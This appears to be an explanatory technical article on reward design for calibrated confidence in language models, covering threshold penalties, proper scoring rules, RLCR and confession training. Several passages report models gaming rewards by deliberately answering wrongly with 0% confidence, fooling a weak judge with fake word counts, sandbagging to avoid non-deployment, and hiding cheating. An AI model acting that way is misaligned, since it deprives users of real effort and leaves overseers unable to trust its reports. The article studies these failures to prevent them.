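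Asking the same question several times with different thresholds also narrows down p. If the thresholds are 0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9, a model with a 0.80 chance of being right should answer the first three times and abstain the fourth, while a model with a 0.99 chance should answer every time. Models with chances of 0.80 and 0.85 should still behave the same way.

Kalai and colleagues used these four thresholds to test Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. Stating the rule clearly was therefore not enough to make these models follow it well.

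The researchers also tried to reduce errors by having the model answer twice, compare its answers, and abstain if it judged them inconsistent. This lowered ordinary accuracy in all four models, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro. But when the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the method raised all four models' penalized scores, from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who selects methods by accuracy would therefore reject this one even though it improves the penalized score. These tests used finished models, so they do not show the effect of training a model on the penalized score.

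### Averaging over thresholds

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turn the threshold penalty into a reward for stated confidence. The model gives an answer and a confidence c without knowing the threshold t. A rule outside the model then shows the answer if c is at least t, and otherwise replaces it with "I don't know". The reward is the average score over all thresholds.

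The simplest case weights all thresholds from 0 to 1 equally and uses the version of the score that gives 1, t or 0 points. A right answer earns 1 at every threshold up to c and t at every threshold above it, which averages to c + (1 − c²)/2. A wrong answer earns nothing up to c and t above it, which averages to (1 − c²)/2. The expected reward and its slope are therefore

E(c, p) = p·c + (1 − c²)/2 and dE/dc = p − c.

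The expected reward rises until c reaches p and then falls, so the honest report is the only best one. Suppose a model with a chance of 0.80 states 99%. The rule now shows its answer at every threshold between 0.80 and 0.99, where abstaining would have earned more, and the total loss is 0.19²/2, or about 0.018. Under the single threshold of 0.75, the same exaggeration cost nothing. (Doubling this reward and subtracting 1 gives the sum of a correctness reward and the Brier score that Damani and colleagues use.)

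Tan and colleagues prove a general version for the original penalties. If w(t) is the weight on threshold t, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt and g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t)·t/(1 − t) dt.

Differentiating gives f′(c) = w(c) and g′(c) = −w(c)·c/(1 − c), so the function h from the derivative test is −w(c)/(1 − c). The reward is therefore at least weakly proper if the weight w(c) is never negative, and strictly proper if it is positive everywhere between 0 and 1. This is Schervish's mixture of thresholds again, except that the choice is whether to answer instead of whether to carry an umbrella.

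However, equal weights do not always give the same reward. With the original penalties and w(t) = 1, the formulas give f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c), so a wrong answer stated with 99% confidence loses about 3.6 points. Under the doubled reward above, it loses only 0.98. The rewards differ because the gaps between outcomes in the original score are 1/(1 − t) times as large as in the 1, t, 0 version, and this factor grows with the threshold. Both rewards are strictly proper, but a developer who reads only that a reward "averages uniformly over thresholds" can't tell how severely it penalizes overconfidence.

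### Training with thresholds

Wu and colleagues first tried the more direct approach. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems with GRPO, drew a new threshold t for each training example, and stated it in the prompt. On the 2024 AIME, the model abstained about equally often whatever the threshold was. It abstained too much at t = 0, where it should always answer, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1.

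They attribute the failure to noisy optimization. The size of the penalty may have contributed, since it is 99 points at t = 0.99 and its average over uniformly drawn thresholds is infinite. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would limit this effect if all responses in a group shared a threshold, so the penalty's size is probably not the whole explanation. The published results also stop after 60 training steps, which is too few to rule the approach out. Averaging each response's score over all the thresholds avoids the noise that comes from drawing one at random.

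For the main experiments, the researchers trained the same model to state a confidence between 0 and 1 after its answer. They tested it on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed version of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.1% | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
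| Correctness-only | 36.1% | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Average, equal weights | 39.5% | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average, more weight near 0 and 1 | 36.4% | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Correctness-only, confidence from the critic | 38.7% | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

With 100 problems, differences of a few points in accuracy mean little, but none of the methods seems to have made the model less accurate. The improvement in confidence reports is too large to dismiss. A model that is right 39.5% of the time and reports 39.5% confidence on every question would have a Brier score of 0.24, while the model trained with equal weights scored 0.16. After correctness-only training, the model did far worse than the equivalent constant forecast, which would have scored 0.23. The results on the easier 2024 AIME were similar. Calibration error was 0.03 with equal weights and 0.22 with the correctness-only reward.

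In the last row of the table, the confidence is the critic's prediction of the reward at the final token, not a confidence the model states. The critic is the separate network that PPO uses for its baseline. It learns by minimizing a squared error, which is strictly proper, and under a correctness-only reward it predicts the chance that the answer is right. So a strictly proper objective produced good confidence estimates in the critic even though the model's own reward was flat in stated confidence. The critic does not make the model's statements more honest, but a developer who already trains with PPO gets these estimates with almost no extra computation.

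The paper's main comparison is with GPT-5 and uses a measure called SNR gain. To compute it, the paper takes the ratio of right to wrong answers shown, averaged over all thresholds, divides it by the same ratio when the model always answers, and takes the logarithm. Because the rule shows a response at every threshold up to its stated confidence, SNR gain equals the logarithm of mean confidence on right answers divided by mean confidence on wrong ones. If the logarithm is natural, the model trained with equal weights stated about 2.2 times as much confidence on right answers as on wrong ones, and GPT-5 about 1.2 times. GPT-5 was much more accurate, at 68%. But it had received only a prompt asking for its confidence, while the smaller model had trained on exactly this task, so the comparison is better evidence of what such training adds than of the two models' ability to judge their own answers.

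The researchers then tested the mathematics-trained model on SimpleQA without further training.

| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.2% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Average, equal weights | 5.8% | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Correctness-only, confidence from the critic | 3.1% | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that calibration is a skill that transfers between subjects, and describe the model's calibration error as on par with Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its error was close to Gemini's 0.45, but Grok 4's was 0.31. The model was also still badly overconfident, since always stating 6% confidence would have given a Brier score of about 0.05. It may be fairer to say that part of the improvement transferred. The critic lost more of its advantage than stated confidence did.

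### Confidence in each step

The same researchers also had the model attach a confidence to every step of its solution. They had no labels for the steps during training, so they combined the confidences into one number and scored it against the final answer with the equal-weights reward. One version used the product of the confidences and the other used the smallest.

Under both versions, different step reports can earn the same reward. Under the product, ten steps at 80% each give a total of about 11%, and so do nine steps at 100% and one at 11%. The reward is strictly proper for the total, but it is the same for every set of step reports that gives that total. Under the minimum, only the lowest stated confidence affects the reward, so the model can state any higher value for the other steps. The minimum can also reward false reports. If ten steps each have an independent 80% chance of being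 right, and the answer is right only if they all are, the best policy is to state about 11% for one of them.

In practice the minimum did better. With GPT-5 judging whether each step was right, AUROC on BeyondAIME was 0.79 for the minimum, 0.74 for the product and 0.62 for the starting model. Wu and colleagues observe that incorrect solutions often contain several errors, so the product's independence assumption does not hold. The minimum also encourages the model to single out the weakest step, which is what a reader checking the solution needs. So a reward that doesn't determine the step reports can still improve them, although no one could have predicted from the formula alone which version would work better.

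### Admissions in words

A program can grade a stated probability by comparing it with the outcome, but a model's account of whether it followed its instructions or cheated on a test is harder to grade. OpenAI researchers have trained models to write such accounts, which they call confessions. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, a follow-up to their original paper.

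After the model answers, it gets another prompt to report on its answer. In the report, the model lists the objectives a good answer should have met, assesses whether its answer met each one, and mentions any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge model scores the report for honesty alone and doesn't need the correct answer to the task. The score for the original answer stays the same whatever the model admits. This is essential because, if an admission lowered that score, a model that had cheated successfully would get more reward by hiding the cheating.

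The judge can make mistakes, so the reward may be exploitable, but the researchers argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn it. Suppose that on a hard programming task, a model has a 10% chance of passing the tests with a real solution and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on the task. If the model then falsely reports that it didn't cheat, it might also fool the judge 50% of the time. But if it admits to cheating, it can point to the line of code where it did so. If the judge accepts this evidence more than 50% of the time, admitting it earns more than lying.

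One experiment tested this with a deliberately weak judge that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with a set number of words. It learned to write "(12)" after sentences that did not have twelve words, and the judge became worse at noticing failures in the answers. The same judge scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose during training to nearly 100%. This is good evidence for the argument when an admission is easy to verify. Barak and colleagues also report that models more often fail to confess when they broke a rule because they were confused. Such a confession is false but not dishonest, and a reward for honesty can't correct it unless the model can find the mistake.

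Whether a reward for honesty favours precise admissions over vague ones depends on how the judge scores vague statements, which can be true. Suppose the model can say "I failed", "I may have failed" or "I complied", and the judge gives 1 point to any statement that isn't false. "I may have failed" then always earns 1. Saying "I failed" also earns 1 if the model is certain it failed, but only 0.9 on average if it is 90% sure. No policy would earn more than hedging every time, and a model that did so would give no information about whether it had failed.

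Partial credit for the hedge solves most of this problem. If "I may have failed" earns 0.75, a definite statement is better whenever it has more than a 75% chance of being true. The hedge then works like "I don't know" in the threshold rule and has the same limitation. A model that is 80% sure it failed and one that is certain both maximize their expected reward by saying "I failed", so the reward is still only weakly proper for the probability of failure.

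The evidence suggests that OpenAI's training favoured explicit admissions. For several kinds of bad behaviour that the training had not covered, the researchers compared the model's confessions before and after training. A separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups, including explicit admissions tied to a failed objective, statements of uncertainty, and confessions that didn't mention the behaviour. When the behaviour had occurred, training made explicit admissions considerably more common and explicit uncertainty less common. Training changed little when the behaviour hadn't occurred. This is indirect evidence about the reward, because the model may also have become better at recognizing its own failures.

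The one apparent setback was in a test of *sandbagging*, which means doing badly on purpose. The prompt told the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, fewer confessions counted as full admissions. The researchers read the failures and found that most were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to stay under the limit. Such a confession is true but incomplete, and a judge that checks only for false statements would accept it.

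A developer could test for this by writing two true confessions for the same transcript, one naming the exact failure and its reason and the other stating only that something may have gone wrong, and comparing the judge's scores. If the scores are equal, the reward is flat between the two. The test would also need to include transcripts without any failure, because a judge that favors detailed admissions too strongly could reward invented ones.

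### Questions nobody can check

All these rewards depend on someone being able to verify the report. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on what feedback can achieve when that isn't always possible. Suppose an evaluator labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes on the training examples, but would miss subtle faults in harder code. One agent reports its own best guess, and another predicts what the evaluator would say. They give the same answers during training and earn the same reward, but differ on the harder code. The main theorem shows that if a training method treats all agents that perform optimally under the training conditions ("robustly capable" agents) alike, it may produce the second agent instead of the honest one. A related theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an agent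 can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is of the second kind. The framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables, that the agent is not mistaken about what it observes, and that an honest answer names the value the agent considers most likely, rather than a probability. A strictly proper reward wouldn't solve the problem, because calculating it requires the true outcome, which the evaluator doesn't have for the harder code. However, the main theorem doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a dishonest agent, and it doesn't cover methods that favour honest agents by other means, such as feedback based on a model's internal activations.

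## Choosing a strictly proper reward that still rewards correct answers

A strictly proper reward for confidence can teach a model to stop trying to answer. Under the Brier score alone, if an answer has probability p of being right, an honest confidence report earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.09 when p is 0.9. A model that writes nonsense and states 0% confidence earns 0, because the answer is sure to be wrong and the report is accurate. A real attempt earns as much only if it is certain to be right. The log score has the same flaw.

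Models do learn this strategy. Damani and colleagues took a model that correctness-only training had brought to 63% accuracy on HotpotQA and trained it further on the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to zero. It gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, so its ECE and Brier score were both a perfect 0. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on four question sets with either the Brier score or the log score as the only reward, and accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty. They use the term *confidence reward hacking* for a model answering wrongly on purpose, with low stated confidence, because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. A developer who compared models only by calibration error would have picked these as the best in both studies.

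### Adding a point for a right answer

Damani and colleagues' remedy is to add 1 point for a right answer to the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The expected reward is

p·[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)·q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

Both properties the reward needs follow from the last form. For a given answer, p² is fixed and the penalty (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, so only the honest report maximizes the expected reward. An honest report then earns p², which grows with p, so a better answer always earns more. A deliberate error earns 0, less than an honest attempt with any chance of success.

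However, RLCR rewards the same gain in accuracy more when the model is already likely to be right. Raising the chance of being right from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. The correctness-only reward adds 0.10 in both cases. RLCR therefore gives a weaker incentive than correctness-only training to improve on questions the model usually gets wrong, and a stronger one on questions it usually gets right.

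Damani and colleagues state their theorem for a family of rewards that combine a correctness bonus with a "proper" scoring rule. They use "proper" in the weak sense, which even a constant score satisfies, so the theorem alone does not guarantee calibration. The Brier score provides that guarantee because it is strictly proper.

### What RLCR did in training

The first four rows of the table are for models trained on the modified HotpotQA, and the last two are for models trained on mathematics. All the models started from Qwen2.5-7B.

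| Test questions | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets | Correctness-only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Six other datasets | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness-only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

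RLCR lowered accuracy by at most a point on the kind of question it trained on, and it improved every measure of confidence. Its Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, a little better than the 0.24 a model would get by stating its average accuracy of 62% on every question, so the reports carry some information about which answers are correct. On unfamiliar questions the improvement is large, but an ECE of 0.21 is still poor. On unfamiliar datasets, when Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to the same question, the model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100%.

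Unlike the correctness-only model, the RLCR model also analysed its own uncertainty before stating a number. To separate the effect of this analysis from that of the reward, the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis and asked the correctness-only model to write one. ECE on HotpotQA was then 0.09 for the RLCR model and 0.34 for the correctness-only model, so the reward accounts for most of the improvement.

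A weakly proper reward helped much less. It gave 1 point for a right answer, half a point for abstaining and nothing for a wrong answer, and the model trained on it had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.61. The comparison is a little unfair, because that model had never been trained to state a confidence but had to state one in the test.

RLCR's results were weaker with other models. With OLMo-2-7B as the base model, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for correctness-only training, but its AUROC was only 0.58 and its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than a constant forecast's. With Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 0.23, compared with 0.36 for correctness-only training, and its Brier score of 0.28 was worse than a constant forecast's. RLCR beat correctness-only training on calibration every time, but these two models learned little about which of their HotpotQA answers were wrong.

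A separate classifier is a serious alternative. Damani and colleagues trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether the correctness-only model's answers were right. On HotpotQA, the classifier did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics, it ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.78. But it transferred less well to the six other datasets, where its AUROC was 0.58, and it requires running two large models instead of one.

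### How much weight the confidence term can bear

Doubling the Brier term looks like a harmless way to put more emphasis on calibration. An honest report then earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1).

At p = 0.3 this is 0.3 × (−0.4) = −0.12. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. The table shows the average reward for an honest attempt under five reward functions. A deliberate error earns 0 under all of them.

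| Reward | p = 10% | p = 30% | p = 50% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | −0.09 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Correctness + log | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| c if right, c + ln(1 − c) if wrong | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.67 |

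If the Brier term has weight k, an honest attempt earns more on average than a deliberate error only when its chance of being correct is above 1 − 1/k. This threshold is 50% for k = 2 and 75% for k = 4. For k up to 1, an honest attempt never earns less on average than a deliberate error. With the log score at full weight, the threshold is about 65%.

Tan and colleagues give a general condition. In the notation of the derivative test, the curve of honest scores has slope f(p) − g(p), the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers at that confidence. In any proper reward, f never falls and g never rises as confidence increases, so the gap is narrowest at 0%. A reward that has passed the derivative test therefore needs only one more check: at a confidence just above 0%, a right answer must earn at least as much as a wrong one. If it does, a better answer never earns less at any confidence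 level. (Damani and colleagues prove the same result in other notation, but the last line of their proof misprints the slope and omits the correctness bonus.)

At 0% confidence, the gap between the reward for a right answer and the reward for a wrong one is 1 − k, where k is the weight on the Brier term. Keeping this gap from being negative requires k ≤ 1. With the log score, the gap is minus infinity at any positive weight, because a right answer stated with 0% confidence gets an unlimited penalty.

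Damani and colleagues summarize their condition as a requirement that the scoring rule be bounded. This can mislead, because only the penalty for right answers at low confidence matters here. The doubled Brier score is bounded but fails with a 1-point bonus. The reward in the last row of the table passes even though it is unbounded, with a penalty for wrong answers that grows without limit as stated confidence approaches 100%.

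A small log term is safe in practice. With a weight of 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, a better answer can earn less only when its chance of being right is below 1 in 203. Tan and colleagues converted whole percentages so that the lowest possible report was 1 in 202, so no report could fall in that range.

### Which questions the model gives up on

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with each of these rewards. The table gives its accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions, in that order.

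| Reward | BigMath | DeepMath | Modified HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 95 / 75 / 32% | 53 / 39 / 42% | 63 / 43 / 21% |
| Correctness + Brier | 95 / 75 / 31% | 51 / 38 / 40% | 63 / 42 / 20% |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log | 95 / 74 / 31% | 53 / 41 / 43% | 63 / 42 / 21% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 95 / 75 / 32% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 53 / 23 / 10% |
| Correctness + log | 94 / 70 / 27% | 0 / 0 / 0% | 20 / 6 / 2% |

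On the modified HotpotQA, the model trained with the doubled Brier term hacked the reward selectively, as the formula predicts. It lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. Near the end of training, hacking models gave answers such as "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Selective hacking is harder to notice than a collapse, and Tan and colleagues warn that overall accuracy could rise during training while the model stops attempting the hardest questions.

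The formula predicts when giving up earns more reward than trying, but not whether a model will learn to give up. The model answered about a third of the hard BigMath questions correctly, well below the 50% break-even point, yet doubling the Brier term did no damage. This is possibly because many of the model's early failures on BigMath came from problems with the output format, so its accuracy may have risen past 50% on most questions before it learned that giving up earned more reward. On DeepMath, by contrast, even training on correctness alone raised accuracy above 50% only on the easy questions.

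Damani and colleagues also saw hacking in one task but not in another. In a toy task, a model was given up to five draws from a lottery with five options and unknown odds, and had to predict the next draw. Under correctness plus log, it soon gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence nearly every time. Under RLCR, it was right 34% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02. But on HotpotQA, correctness plus log gave 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, with no sign of hacking. A run without hacking is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe on other questions, and checking the formula takes much less work than finding out by training.

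Some developers may want a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong. For this, Tan and colleagues propose subtracting f(a) from the reward for right answers and g(a) from the reward for wrong ones. Honest attempts score lowest when the chance of being right is a, but the paper describes a as the confidence below which abstaining is better. With RLCR's reward and a = 0.3, an honest attempt with chance p of being right earns (p − 0.3)² on average. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0.09, so an attempt is better only if p is above 60%. A developer can instead set the break-even point at a chance t by giving RLCR's Brier term a weight of 1/(1 − t), which is about 1.43 for t = 30%. The collapse on DeepMath is a reason for caution, since a model that starts out weak may give up on questions it could have learned to answer.

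### Training only the confidence

Hacking is possible because the confidence reward also affects the answer. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by splitting each response in two. The model first writes an answer, which the training algorithm treats as part of the prompt. The model then states a confidence from 0 to 10, and the algorithm updates the model using only the confidence tokens. The reward is the log score, clipped to keep it finite. Because the answer is fixed before the reward applies, the model earns nothing extra by making a deliberate error, and the limit on the weight of the confidence term no longer matters.

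They trained five models on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions.

| Model | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 63% → 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.88 | 67% → 65% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.53 → 0.15 | 0.60 → 0.91 | 42% → 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 → 0.13 | 0.58 → 0.89 | 52% → 53% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.86 | 67% → 68% |

Accuracy could still have changed, because the same parameters produce both the answer and the confidence, but it moved by less than 2 points in every model. The gains in AUROC are the most impressive result. The models evidently had a good deal of information about which answers were wrong and had not been reporting it. A classifier trained on Llama-3-8B's internal activations did slightly better than the trained model on ECE but worse on AUROC, at 0.82.

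The training transferred only partially to other subjects. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the trained Llama-3-8B's ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE stayed at about 0.29 while its AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

Damani and colleagues tried a similar method on HotpotQA, using a Brier reward and training only the analysis and the confidence. ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right but could barely tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. The difference from Bani-Harouni and colleagues' results may come from the starting model. Bani-Harouni and colleagues began with instruction-tuned models, whereas this model had already been through correctness-only training and stated nearly 100% on almost every question. Damani and colleagues suggest that such a model varies its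 output too little to learn well from further training. They also suspect that learning to answer and learning to judge answers help each other. The studies also differ in their questions and scoring rules, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Training only the confidence seems most attractive for a finished model whose answers must not change.

### How strongly a reward corrects small errors

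Under RLCR, stating a confidence that differs from the true probability by d lowers the expected reward by d². An error of 30 points lowers it by 0.09, but an error of 5 points lowers it by only 0.0025, so a strictly proper reward can be nearly flat around the true probability. Rewards for single responses vary much more. A response that states 70% earns 0.91 if the answer is right and −0.49 if it is wrong. If the true probability is 70%, it would take roughly 140,000 responses stating 70% and as many stating 75% before the difference in average reward was as large as its standard error.

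For other smooth rewards, the derivative test shows that a small error d lowers the expected reward by about ½·|h(p)|·d², so |h| measures how steep the reward is at each point. For the log score, |h| is large near 0% and 100%. If an answer has a 95% chance of being right, stating 99% lowers the expected reward by 0.041 under the log score and 0.0016 under the Brier score.

A strictly proper reward can still give only a weak incentive to report honestly. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) point out that any weakly proper rule becomes strictly proper when mixed with an arbitrarily small share of a strictly proper one. They conclude that the distinction is not meaningful when looking for the rule with the strongest incentives. So even when a reward is strictly proper, it is worth a developer's time to calculate how much a typical misreport would lower the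 expected reward.

A developer can't make the reward steeper everywhere without inviting deliberate errors. Suppose that a right answer stated with 100% confidence earns 1 and a wrong one stated with 0% earns 0. To prevent hacking, a right answer stated with 0% must earn at least 0. The reward for a right answer can therefore rise by at most 1 over the whole scale. It rises at the rate (1 − c)·|h(c)|, so

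∫₀¹ (1 − c)·|h(c)| dc ≤ 1.

RLCR uses up this allowance with |h| = 2 at every confidence level. Another reward can be steeper at some confidence levels only if it is flatter at others. Because of the factor 1 − c, steepness uses little of the allowance near 100% confidence and much more near 0%.

### Paying for precision

One way to decide where the reward should be steep is to ask which errors a forecaster would then work to remove. Neyman (2024) studies this in a chapter of *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* based on work with Noarov and Weinberg. A forecaster must state the probability that a biased coin will land heads tomorrow, and every bias is equally likely at the start. The forecaster can learn more by flipping the coin today, but each flip costs κ, as in Noarov's example of costly simulations. Strictly proper rules differ in how many flips they make worthwhile.

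When flips are cheap, the forecaster stops after about

n = √(p(1 − p)·G″(p) / 2κ)

flips, where G″ is the curvature of the honest scores and equals |h|. To compare rules fairly, Neyman rescales them so that a forecaster who knows nothing expects 0 and one who knows the bias exactly expects 1 on average. At a cost of 0.001 per flip, the rescaled Brier score then pays for about 55 flips of a fair coin but only 24 flips of a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The log score pays for about 51 in both cases.

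Neyman combines these numbers into an index of the forecaster's expected error, where lower is better. For squared error, the index is the average of √(x(1 − x)/G″(x)) over all biases x. It is about 0.080 for the Brier score and 0.073 for the log score, so the log score leads to about 9% less squared error. The best rule depends on how heavily large errors count. For squared error, a rule even harsher than the log score near 0% and 100% is close to the best. Among familiar rules, the log score is close to the best for the fourth power of the error, and the Brier score for the sixteenth power, which is dominated by the largest errors. The differences between common rules are modest, and the size of the reward also has a weak effect, since halving the typical error takes a reward sixteen times as large relative to the cost of a flip.

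Li and colleagues reach a very different answer by changing the problem. Their forecaster makes one choice, whether to investigate, and the score must stay between 0 and 1. The best rule is then V-shaped, with a single threshold at the probability the forecaster would state without investigating. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and an investigation would move them to 40% or 60%. Investigating raises their expected score by 0.10 under the V-shaped rule and by 0.01 under the Brier score. In general, if investigating raises the expected score by c under the best rule, it may raise it by as little as c² under the Brier score.

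This rule is only weakly proper, and its threshold has to be in the right place. A threshold at 50%, for example, does not reward effort that could move a forecaster from 80% to either 70% or 90%. Li and colleagues prove that no bounded rule chosen without knowing the starting point can guarantee more than 32c², so the Brier score is within a constant factor of the best available. The Brier score is a sensible default because training questions vary widely in difficulty and a developer rarely knows the model's initial belief about each one.

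Both analyses assume that the forecaster weighs a known amount of effort against the expected gain. A language model in training faces no such explicit tradeoff unless the developer penalizes long responses. The results are best read as a guide to where more careful reasoning can increase the reward.

### Tolerating overconfidence or underconfidence

A model that could always report the exact probability would do so under any strictly proper reward. Real models make errors, and rewards differ in which errors they punish more. Tan and colleagues order a range of rewards by this property. All of them pass the check against hacking, and all use the whole allowance for steepness except the correctness-only reward, which is flat everywhere. In *Overconfidence-k*, |h(c)| is proportional to 1/(c + 1/k), so the reward is steepest near 0%. In *Underconfidence-k*, it is proportional to 1/(1 − c + 1/k),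 so the reward is steepest near 100%. As k shrinks, both approach RLCR's reward. As k grows, *Overconfidence-k* approaches the correctness-only reward, and *Underconfidence-k* approaches what Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid, which gives c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one.

The table gives the expected loss from two opposite errors when an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

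| Reward | Cost of stating 90% | Cost of stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.130 | 0.047 |

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B with rewards from this range. Average confidence relative to accuracy mostly followed the predicted order, except for Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses broke the required format. On BigMath, RLCR's reward and the hybrid both produced well-calibrated models. Overconfidence-1000 is strictly proper, but training on it left Qwen2.5-3B only slightly less overconfident than correctness-only training did. This is good evidence that steepness matters in practice as well as strict propriety.

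Harsher penalties for overconfidence may reduce accuracy where a model is weak. On easy DeepMath questions, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy was 53% with the correctness-only reward, 51% with RLCR's, 49% with Underconfidence-4 and 33% with the hybrid. On the other three question sets, the hybrid's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of that from correctness-only training. A likely reason is that these rewards give little for attempts that will probably fail. An honest attempt with a 10% chance of being right earns an average of 0.10 under the correctness-only reward, 0.062 under Overconfidence-1000, 0.010 under RLCR and 0.005 under the hybrid. A deliberate error never earns more than an honest attempt under the hybrid, but on questions like these it earns almost as much. A larger bonus for right answers may help a model that starts with low accuracy. If the bonus added to the Brier score is 2 points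 instead of 1, the same attempt earns an average of 0.11, and the penalty for misreporting confidence stays the same.

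## Getting training to follow a strictly proper reward

A strictly proper reward determines which report earns the most on average, but the training algorithm still has to find that report. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR's reward, which has a single best report for every answer. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

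### Confidence values the model rarely states

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce outputs that a model samples, and the gradient for each confidence value is proportional to the probability of stating it. If a model states one value with probability 1 − ε, the absolute values of the gradients on all its confidence logits sum to at most 2ε under the Brier score.

For example, a model whose answers are right 60% of the time might state 95% confidence in 99 responses out of 100 and 60% in the other one. The expected Brier reward is −0.24 for stating 60% and about −0.36 for stating 95%. These rewards differ by 0.1225, so the gradient is 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.1225, or about +0.0012, for the logit of 60%, and −0.0012 for the logit of 95%. Both gradients would be 25 times as large if the model stated the two values equally often. With a step size of 1, plain gradient ascent would need about 440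 updates before the model stated 60% half the time. It would need only 54 if the model started by stating 60% one time in ten, and about 4,100 if it started at one time in a thousand.

Optimizers such as Adam rescale small gradients, so a real model may not learn this slowly. But in groups of eight responses, a value with a 1% probability appears in only about 8% of groups, and the other groups contain no direct evidence about it. A model that already gives the best report every time also has a small gradient, so a small gradient isn't always a bad sign.

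While Qwen3-8B trained on RLCR's reward, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. It kept using few distinct confidence values per question. The researchers conclude that the model moved probability among a few common values, which brought average confidence closer to accuracy but did not separate right answers from wrong ones.

RLCR did better in their tests, raising AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82 on eight mathematics benchmarks and from 0.66 to 0.69 on eight benchmarks in other subjects. A concentrated confidence prior therefore seems to slow learning rather than stop it.

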